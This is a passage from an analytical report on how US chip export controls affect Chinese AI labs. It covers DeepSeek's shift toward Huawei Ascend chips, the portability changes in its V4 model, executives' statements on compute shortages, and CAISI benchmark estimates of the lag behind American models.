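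According to ChinaTalk, Liang said in a private meeting that other Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". This remark is harder to explain as salesmanship, because he made it privately and it could bring legal trouble. If it is accurate, the controls had made chips harder for DeepSeek to get without cutting off the supply.

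Other answers from the meeting contradict the claim that compute explains everything. According to part of an unconfirmed transcript, translated by the newsletter The Low Down, Liang said that DeepSeek's gap in post-training came mainly from a lack of high-quality labelled data. He said American companies had started earlier and "the bottleneck is time". He thought neither money nor chips would let DeepSeek expand this work faster, although he had said earlier that labelling on the American scale was too expensive for DeepSeek. About half of the company's core researchers were working on it.

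Liang also told the investors that exploratory research needs very few chips because it depends on ideas. If so, a chip shortage would do little to stop DeepSeek from inventing a new method, but could still stop it from testing that method in a large model. He described the shortage of skilled people as temporary. He complained that far too many Chinese companies were building foundation models, which spread the country's resources thinly. A laboratory can therefore be short of chips partly because its Chinese rivals have them.

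### Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent in January 2026

Several of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors spoke at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing, on 10 January 2026. The moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this "a dangerous question", because speakers at such events were not supposed to be discouraging. He then put the chance at 20%, which he called "very optimistic", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

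Lin said that American computing power might exceed "ours" by one to two orders of magnitude, or 10 to 100 times. The low end agrees with Lennart Heim's 2025 estimate for the two countries. Lin also said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research for the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to meet existing delivery commitments.

This can make the gap in compute for research larger than the gap in total compute. If an American company has 100,000 chips and uses 60% of them to serve customers, it has 40,000 left for research and training. If a Chinese company has 10,000 chips and uses 80% of them to serve customers, it has 2,000 left. The American company then has ten times as many chips in total but 20 times as many for developing new models.

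Lin said that limited resources led his team to test ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters in 2023, because it could not run every experiment on one with 7 billion. Laboratories with plenty of chips also try ideas on small models first, so the practice does not prove a severe shortage. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a team with few chips discovers this later.

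Lin also saw an advantage in scarcity. He said companies with few chips have to design their algorithms and computer systems together, while rich companies have little incentive to do so and sometimes waste chips on models that turn out to be useless. This supports the Brookings argument that scarcity encourages efficiency. But Lin gave Chinese companies only a one-in-five chance of taking the lead, so he evidently didn't think the efficiency made up for the shortage.

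News reports made Lin's answer sound more like a judgment of US policy. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that executives at the conference pointed to computing constraints and US export controls, and gave Lin's estimate as less than 20%. Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent". In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin says 20% and does not mention the controls.

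Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, was also pessimistic at the conference, but not because of chips. He said the gap with the United States "might still be widening". He argued that people had been comparing Chinese models with other open models, while most American models were closed. Later he spoke of a gap in research at company laboratories, and he doubted that simply training on more data was still worth the cost. He wanted people such as Lin to spend less time on deliveries and more on new ideas.

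Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful and thought the chance of a Chinese lead was "quite high". He said that if compute became the bottleneck, much would depend on whether China could make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. But he thought it mattered more that too few Chinese researchers were willing to take big risks instead of working on problems that others had already shown to be solvable.

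Lin's testimony deserves some extra weight because his audience wanted a more hopeful answer. The statements by Tang and Yao show that even people who know the industry well disagreed about what limited it most. Yao's own company, Tencent, gave chips more prominence seven months later. In August 2026 Dowson Tong, who runs its cloud business, wrote in its staff magazine that a severe shortage of computing power across the company had slowed model training and products, according to a report in Chinese, *Tencent executive responds to doubts that Tencent was slow in AI* (Zheng, 2026). Tong was responding to criticism that Tencent had been slow, so the shortage was a convenient excuse. He also said that Tencent had rebuilt its Hunyuan model several times, which must have taken time too.

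### What companies said after the November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026, a new US rule began requiring a licence before data centres outside the United States can provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. A week earlier, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies worried about such a rule were rushing to reserve Nvidia chips. The rush is useful evidence of their need for chips, because a company that exaggerates a shortage in public has no reason to spend money as if the shortage were real.

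Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026)). He said that Tencent faced limits on both renting computing power and building its own, and that the next version of Hunyuan might take longer (TMTPost, *Tencent: it may take longer to release the next version of the model* (2026), also in Chinese). Perhaps to calm investors, Lau added that Tencent's training was becoming more efficient every year.

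Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres (Kok, Yew and Ng's *Jensen Huang is back* (2026)). Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028 (EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026)). Tencent and Alibaba are large, profitable companies, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain their warnings. Bad news can also hurt their share prices, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate, although it is easier for them to blame a delay on a foreign rule than on poor management.

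Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. The delay therefore can't be attributed to the chip rules alone.

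Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. Lin meant gains like this when he said that scarcity forces companies to be efficient.

Start-ups such as Moonshot are probably the most exposed. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. They also quote Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, who thinks that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba will cope best because they invested early in data centres at home, while start-ups would have to rent from these rivals. According to Ho, buyers such as DeepSeek already wait more than a year for the latest chips. If so, even a company with plenty of cash cannot get the chips it needs quickly.

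### Reasons to exaggerate or play down the shortage

A laboratory head might say that chips are scarce to get help from the Chinese government. Liang had access to officials, who invited him to give his views on policy at a symposium in January 2025 (Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*). A national AI investment fund also joined DeepSeek's 2026 funding round, although Liang told investors that the government would not give him "a single cent". A laboratory head might also want to persuade Washington to loosen the controls, but complaining about chips is a poor way to do so, because American supporters of the controls quote such complaints as evidence that the controls work.

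Companies that sell Chinese chips have the opposite incentive. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argued in June 2025 that open-source design and new ways of packaging chips would let China shrug off the controls (Lim 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). Later that year, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the controls (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). People who use the chips were less confident. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that practitioners at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 repeatedly put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the world's best.

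Reports of a shortage come from a technical paper, a notice to customers, a private meeting and an earnings call. The speakers had different audiences and different reasons to distort the truth, so they probably did not all invent it. But a real shortage can have several causes, including restrictions by the Chinese government. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to enter from Hong Kong, 30 times the number attributed to DeepSeek in the leaked minutes.

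The warnings of November 2026 are the best evidence that the US rules themselves hinder Chinese AI laboratories, because companies changed their plans within days of a particular rule. The warnings reveal little about how much the rules hinder them. Most of the figures Chinese executives have given don't isolate the effect of the controls, because they compare China with the United States, and the two would differ even without controls.

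| Source | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, July 2024 | 4 times | Compute that Chinese and leading foreign developers need for the same result |
| Lin, January 2026 | 10 to 100 times | American computing power and "ours" |
| Liang, leaked minutes of 2026 | About 20 times | Compute used by leading American companies and by DeepSeek |
| Sources on Moonshot, November 2026 | 6 months, rising to 12 or more | Time between Moonshot's releases with and without overseas computing |

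Only Moonshot's figure compares the same company with and without a restriction. It is a forecast from unnamed people, it applies only if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, and it excludes any harm the earlier rules had already done.

The US government wanted the controls to slow China's AI and to hold back its chip industry, so even an accurate figure for the delay would not show whether they serve their purpose. Delaying a Hunyuan model would be a small success for the first aim. But Lau told Tencent's investors that in the long run all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips, and that the industry making them was "progressing very fast".

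## DeepSeek's move towards Huawei chips

According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek has faced more pressure than any other Chinese laboratory to prove that domestic chips are good enough, while rivals relied on smuggled chips and Nvidia chips abroad. By December 2026, Huawei's Ascend chips were handling heavy user traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, but there is still no good evidence that DeepSeek has trained a major model entirely on them.

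### From serving R1 to a failed training run

On 1 February 2025, less than two weeks after R1's release, Huawei's cloud business and a start-up called SiliconFlow began offering R1 and V3 on Huawei's Ascend chips. They could move this fast because anyone could download the finished models, and running a finished model (inference) is much easier than training one.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for R1's successor. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the newspaper's sources said that DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on them. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

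36Kr later reported that DeepSeek had a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025, according to ChinaTalk's translation. It attributed V4's late release partly to DeepSeek's effort to move its training software from Nvidia to Ascend and partly to changes in how the company made decisions. One insider said that staff disagreed about the direction of training and struggled to carry out some of Liang Wenfeng's demands. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, who may have been the same people. 36Kr didn't specify which chips the failed run used, so the link between the failure and Ascend is likely but unconfirmed.

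DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025, a week after the Financial Times report, and said that its number format was meant for Chinese chips due out soon. An 8-bit number covers only a narrow range, so software stores a scale factor with each block of numbers. In V3.1 every scale factor is a power of two, so a chip designed for this format can rescale numbers with very little computation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also support the format, so the choice did not prove that DeepSeek was moving to Huawei.

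On 29 September DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2, and Huawei announced the same day that its Ascend chips could run the model, again for inference. Huawei had presumably received the model in advance.

### Why training is harder to move than inference

A training run needs thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks. If one fails, the others usually have to stop and restart from the last saved version. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 2,000 chips has about one failure a day. A group of 16 chips that serves users has one about every four months, and when one of those chips fails, the company can send the group's users to another group.

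Training also puts more load on the links between chips. After each step, the chips must combine their corrections to the model's parameters. Inference skips this because it doesn't change the parameters. Training chips also need memory for intermediate results and running averages, which forces engineers to spread the model over more chips.

Training also requires more software, because every operation in a model needs a second routine for the backward pass. Nvidia and its customers have spent years improving these routines, while Huawei's users often have to write their own. Small numerical errors are also more dangerous in training because they can build up over thousands of steps and ruin the model, while an error in inference usually spoils only one answer.

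Industry sources cited by the Financial Times blamed the trouble with Chinese hardware on unstable chips, slow links between them and inferior software. A large training run can go wrong even on well-tested hardware. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes sudden jumps in error while training V4, which returning to an earlier saved version of the model fixed only temporarily.

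### What V4 changed to become portable

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) notes that no earlier DeepSeek technical report had described testing the same technique on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware.

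For V3, DeepSeek's engineers wrote some code in PTX, a language that works only on Nvidia chips. For V4, they wrote most of the performance-critical routines in TileLang. In TileLang, a programmer describes a calculation on blocks of numbers, and a compiler turns the description into instructions for a particular chip. Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips then requires a good compiler for those chips and some tuning, but engineers don't have to rewrite every routine from scratch.

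V4 also stores its experts' parameters in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Each block of 32 numbers shares one 8-bit scale factor, again a power of two:

(32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per parameter

DeepSeek stores the model's experts in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format. They take up about half as much memory as they would with 8-bit numbers, so a chip has about half as much expert data to read when the model answers a user. DeepSeek introduced the format only in post-training, during which the model adjusts to the rounding. The 4-bit numbers convert to 8-bit ones without loss, so the company could keep its existing training code. MXFP4 is an open standard that both Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell support.

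The third change is a combined routine that runs the communication between experts at the same time as computation. V3 overlapped the computation for one batch of text with the communication for another. V4 instead divides the experts into small groups. While the chips compute for one group, they send tokens to the next and return the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested the routine on Nvidia and Ascend chips and reports that it made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and up to 1.96 times as fast where delay matters most.

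The report also gives a formula for how fast the links must be. Each time V4-Pro sends a token to an expert, the chips perform 6hd operations and transfer 3h bytes, where h is the number of values that represent the token and d is the expert's width, 3,072. Communication stays hidden as long as:

computing speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second therefore needs links of about 49 gigabytes per second, roughly what each of DeepSeek's H800s had through InfiniBand. A slower chip can use slower links, which helps Huawei. DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this ratio of computing speed to link speed, because faster links bring little further benefit.

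V4 is better described as a model that DeepSeek can move between suppliers than as one built for Chinese chips. A Chinese technology blogger quoted by ChinaTalk concluded that it is "from top to bottom, a model designed for domestic chips", but all three changes are useful on Nvidia's chips too. DeepSeek checked its TileLang routines against handwritten Nvidia code, and the version of the combined routine that it published with V4 runs on Nvidia chips.

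### Which chips DeepSeek used to train V4

News outlets disagreed about which chips V4 was trained on. Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain "entirely by training on domestic Ascend chips". ChinaTalk wrote that V4 "was still trained on Nvidia chips", but elsewhere in the same article called this only probable. DeepSeek did not disclose the hardware, as Baptista and Wang reported for Reuters on the day of the release.

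Huawei made a narrower claim than Tom's Hardware did. According to Baptista, also for Reuters, Huawei said that its Ascend 950 systems fully supported V4 and that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training. Support means only that the chips can run the model. Huawei, unlike American chipmakers, had received V4 early so that it could prepare. Quartz (2026) noted that nobody outside the companies knew how much of the training each supplier's chips had done.

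Most of the evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. The starting values of both V4 models match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg, smugglers took these chips from dismantled data centres abroad. DeepSeek's technical report also describes a routine for the backward pass, a step used only in training, in terms of the processing units in Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek trained V4 with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Huawei's Ascend 910C cannot process directly. Huawei's first chip that can, the 950, was not due until early 2026, when V4's training was nearly over or already finished.

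DeepSeek therefore probably pretrained both versions on Nvidia chips. Huawei's claim can still be true, because DeepSeek could have used Ascend chips for a later stage of V4-Flash's training. But Huawei wants to sell chips for training, and "part" could mean anything from a major stage to a brief trial.

### An outside team's test on Huawei chips

The evidence is much better for a later project, in which a research team that included Huawei post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported the result on 5 June. The team used at least 1,000 chips, according to a post by the Shenzhen city government.

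*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), published in July, gives the technical details. The team adjusted all of V4-Pro's parameters to improve it at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The model's average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

With publicly available software, the team initially used only 11.67% of the chips' peak computing power for useful calculation. It later raised this to 34.22%. V3's pretraining achieved a similar share, about a third of the H800's 16-bit peak. But the 910C's peak is lower, at roughly 750 trillion operations per second against the H800's 990 trillion. Each 910C therefore did about 257 trillion useful operations per second, compared with about 340 trillion for each of DeepSeek's H800s, which had the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic.

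The bottlenecks were different from those DeepSeek had faced on the H800. Before the improvements, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time, but traffic to and from the experts accounted for only about a seventh of that. Huawei's system joins 384 chips with fast links, which handled this traffic well. Memory was the bigger problem. Each processor had only 64 gigabytes, so the team had to split individual layers among several processors, which DeepSeek had avoided with V3. The team also rejected a variant of DualPipe, DeepSeek's method for overlapping computation and communication, because it needed too much memory.

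Software was the other weakness. The slowest routine was the backward pass of V4's attention, which kept the chip's arithmetic units busy less than 10% of the time. The team built an AI agent to rewrite such routines. It made this one about 20% faster and a simpler one nearly 12 times as fast. Such large gains suggest that the original software was poor, but that engineers can improve it quickly.

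Post-training is an easier test than pretraining because it is so much shorter. In the team's stability test, 128 Ascend chips trained V4-Flash for 800 steps without an invalid result. Each step used 128 examples of up to 8,192 tokens:

800 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 0.84 billion tokens

DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many as the team used in its short run. A short run leaves less time for hardware to fail and for numerical errors to build up. The team's run also started from a working model, so a failure would have set it back by days rather than months. The team left reinforcement learning, the method behind R1's reasoning, for future work.

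Pretraining would also need more chips. By the same rule of thumb as for V3, V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. At the speed the team reached, 1,000 of the 910C chips would need about 14 months. Finishing in two and a half months would take nearly 6,000 chips, if they stayed as efficient in a larger cluster. Huawei can supply that many, but it is less certain that they would run reliably for long enough.

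### The plan for V5

DeepSeek has since published much of the software it would need to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of its core tools, including TileLang and its libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between the experts within a model (Shan and Patel, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, SemiAnalysis, 2026). At the start of December it added the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026) reports that this code already handles large-scale user traffic. Outsiders can inspect the software but can't check how much of DeepSeek's traffic runs on it.

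The plans for training are less certain, because all the reports about them rely on unnamed people:

- Liang told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026 (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*).
- DeepSeek is helping Huawei to design future AI chips (The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*).
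- DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper report of 3 November (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training chip.

These reports are consistent, since chips delivered in late 2026 could train a model in 2027. But DeepSeek reportedly had a similar plan in 2025 and had to abandon it. It is better prepared this time because it has its own Ascend software and the 950 supports the number formats that V4 uses.

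Huawei should be able to supply enough chips for one training run. It planned to ship 750,000 of one version of the 950 in 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk estimates that this equals about a week of American chip production, adjusted for quality. Training V5 might take several thousand chips, or tens of thousands if it is much larger than V4. The limited supply would have more effect on DeepSeek's experiments and on the number of users it could serve.

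### How the three readings explain the move

This partnership is the best example for people who think the controls are self-defeating. Jensen Huang said Nvidia's advantage over Huawei lay largely in its software, and DeepSeek's engineers are now writing software for Huawei and giving it away. Shan and Patel describe the arrangement as a trade, in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere and DeepSeek makes those chips useful for leading models. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. But the controls are not the only cause, because the Chinese government reportedly pushed DeepSeek towards Ascend and has held up imports of Nvidia chips. It might have done much the same without the US rules.

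People who think the controls work with a delay can point to DeepSeek's failed training run in 2025, which lost the company months and apparently sent it back to Nvidia for a working model. Their view would be harder to defend if DeepSeek trained a leading model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027. Dario Amodei expected China to take 10 to 15 years to catch up in chips, long after the period he considers decisive, but such a model would mean that China may not need to catch up in chips to compete during that period.

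Critics of how the US government wrote and enforced the rules would argue that tighter rules would have left Huawei with fewer chips to offer DeepSeek. Many of the 910C chips in use probably contain dies that Huawei got from TSMC through shell companies, and foreign memory that it stockpiled. This argument will matter less for the 950 if Huawei can make both the chip and its memory in China.

V5 could help decide between these views, but the result would depend on both how good the model was and which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

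| Outcome for V5 | Controls are futile or self-defeating | Controls work with a delay | Controls are badly drawn and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wholly on Ascend and level with the best American models | Strong support | Serious damage | Support only if Huawei's chips depended on gaps in the rules |
| Trained wholly on Ascend but well behind | Some support, because China would have its own supply of training chips | Support, if a lack of computing power explains the gap | Little evidence either way |
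| Trained on Nvidia chips after another failure on Ascend | Evidence against the claim that China can manage without Nvidia | Support, unless DeepSeek easily gets enough Nvidia chips | Strong support if the chips were smuggled or rented through a gap |

If DeepSeek trained a model wholly on Huawei's Ascend chips, rules on smuggling and renting Nvidia chips would have less effect on it. The United States would have to rely more on restricting the equipment and memory that Huawei needs to make them.

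To count as wholly trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, V5 would have to use them for more than the final run. DeepSeek could test the model's design on Nvidia chips before pretraining it on Ascend, or use Nvidia chips for reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek publishes V5's parameters, researchers could look for the same traces that linked V4 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but those traces would not show anything about the experiments behind the model.

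## How far DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than a month apart, but V3 was further behind its American rivals than R1 was. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet seven to ten months before DeepSeek trained V3, and two later estimates of the lag are similar. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* puts V3 about level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. On a scale where 100 is the best result of the period, V3 scores 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which V3 was level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a model 9.8 months older.

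R1 caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, 130 days (about 4.3 months) after o1-preview's release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and *How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026) both give this figure. Miles Brundage puts the lag at about two months, apparently counting from the full version of o1, released in December 2024. The lag was probably short because OpenAI had only just shown that the method worked, and copying it was still cheap.

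### What CAISI found in 2025

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), 13 of which measured performance.

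The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. That December, CAISI republished the scores beside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released in November. The table gives some of these scores in percent.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | R1 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
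| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| SMT 2025 (competition maths) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

V3.1 trailed the best American model by about one point in general knowledge and by more than 33 points on Cybench, a hacking test. The hacking and software tests require a model to take many steps in a row, so one early mistake can spoil the result. DeepSeek was improving quickly at such work, as V3.1 fixed more than twice as many software faults as R1. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 in competition maths, but CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on V3.1 overall.

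DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness also suffered. One of the American models matched V3.1's performance at a cost 35% lower on average.

### How CAISI measured V4's lag

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models. CAISI found that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

To combine its benchmarks into one score, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Some students answer more questions correctly than others, and some questions defeat more students than others. From the full grid of right and wrong answers, a computer can estimate an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question. CAISI treated 35 AI models as the students and the tasks from 16 benchmarks as the questions. In the version it chose, only the difference between ability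 and difficulty matters:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The difference is 460 points:

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

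GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore about 12.5 times V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which means it solves the task about 93% of the time. If V4-Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 58% of the time. On an easy benchmark where V4-Pro already succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would score less than five points higher, so the two models would look almost equal.

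CAISI fitted one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, and measured the gap between them in months. The choice of benchmarks affects this estimate far more than statistical error does. The margin of error on V4-Pro's score is 28 points, or about half a month of progress at the American frontier, which rose by about 460 points in the eight or nine months after GPT-5.

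### Why other measures range from two months to ten

DeepSeek estimates in its technical report that V4 is three to six months behind the best models, although the gap felt larger to ChinaTalk. CAISI found that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looks about as good as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were only two months old.

Most other measures compare open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Ihle and colleagues measured how long open models took to pass scores on 17 benchmarks after a closed model first passed them. Counting only Chinese open models hardly changed their results for the period since July 2024. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese and American models directly, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American.

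| Measure | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, as read by CAISI | V4-Pro and leading American models | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, on the Artificial Analysis index | V4-Pro and the first closed model with the same score | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | V4 and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4 months on average |
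| Ihle and colleagues, public benchmarks | Open and closed models | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | V4-Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Ihle and colleagues, private benchmarks | Open and closed models | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the spread comes from whether developers could have seen the test. Public questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and companies can tune a model to do well on a familiar benchmark. Both are harder with private tasks. V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in maths, where CAISI used public benchmarks. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap on real work is larger still, because American companies have more business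 customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

Private benchmarks can also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes them perform slightly worse. Ihle and colleagues add that OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, a private maths benchmark, which could have inflated closed models' scores.

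Token use affects the scores because testers limit how much a model may write. CAISI allowed between 500,000 and a million tokens for each software or hacking task, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer, as DeepSeek admitted V3.2 does, reaches the limit sooner. A user who cares about price might accept the lower score anyway. On five of seven benchmarks, V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model CAISI considered comparable in ability and price.

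Release dates also make the lag uncertain. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so the lag behind o3 is four months longer if counted from the announcement. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a score with private models long before they release them. In that case, public measures understate the American lead, unless Chinese companies hold back their models for just as long.

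Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. The Stanford AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart on public leaderboards, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, which used another leaderboard, reported an average gap of 10 to 15% over roughly the same period (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). Neither figure can be converted into months. On CAISI's three maths benchmarks, V4-Pro averaged only two points below GPT-5.5, although it was eight months behind overall.

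### Objections to CAISI's results

CAISI is not a neutral judge, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI could have chosen benchmarks that suited this message, but it says it committed to the set in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. It ran V4-Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the lag. CAISI also found that V4-Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival, which does not fit Lutnick's message.

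Although CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, its estimate of the lag still depends on which ones it chose and how it weighted them. It gives equal weight to five fields, but in two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, it ran only one benchmark on V4-Pro. V4-Pro got some of its worst results on those two, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. The abstract reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, counts as much as all three maths benchmarks together. With more weight on maths and science, the lag would be shorter. A single ability score also hides differences between fields. V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both got 96% on one maths benchmark, but V4-Pro solved fewer than half as many hacking tasks as GPT-5.5.

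Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI keeps its tasks private. Ihle and colleagues found a similar lag on their private benchmarks, which offers some reassurance, but both sets include ARC-AGI-2, so the two results are not fully independent.

Ihle and colleagues did not use CAISI's results. One of them explained in the discussion under their article that CAISI runs models under different conditions from other testers. For example, CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 score for Opus 4.6 is 63%, against about 69% in the official results. This matters less for the lag if the conditions lower every model's scores equally. CAISI used the same tools and budgets for all models, but identical conditions can still suit one model better than another. When CAISI later tested a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the maths scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt the company had supplied.

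Given these objections, eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lag on difficult, unfamiliar work of the kind CAISI chose, but it is probably too long for maths or general knowledge. None of the objections shows that the true lag is two months.

### Whether the gap is growing

The gap was smallest around R1's release and then grew until at least the spring of 2026, according to Ihle and colleagues. Epoch AI's figures for the average gap between open and closed models also rose slightly, from three months to four. ChinaTalk expected models like DeepSeek's to "fall further and further behind", reasoning that American companies were moving to Blackwell chips while DeepSeek was stuck with Hoppers. The traces in V4 that match Blackwell chips undermine that reasoning.

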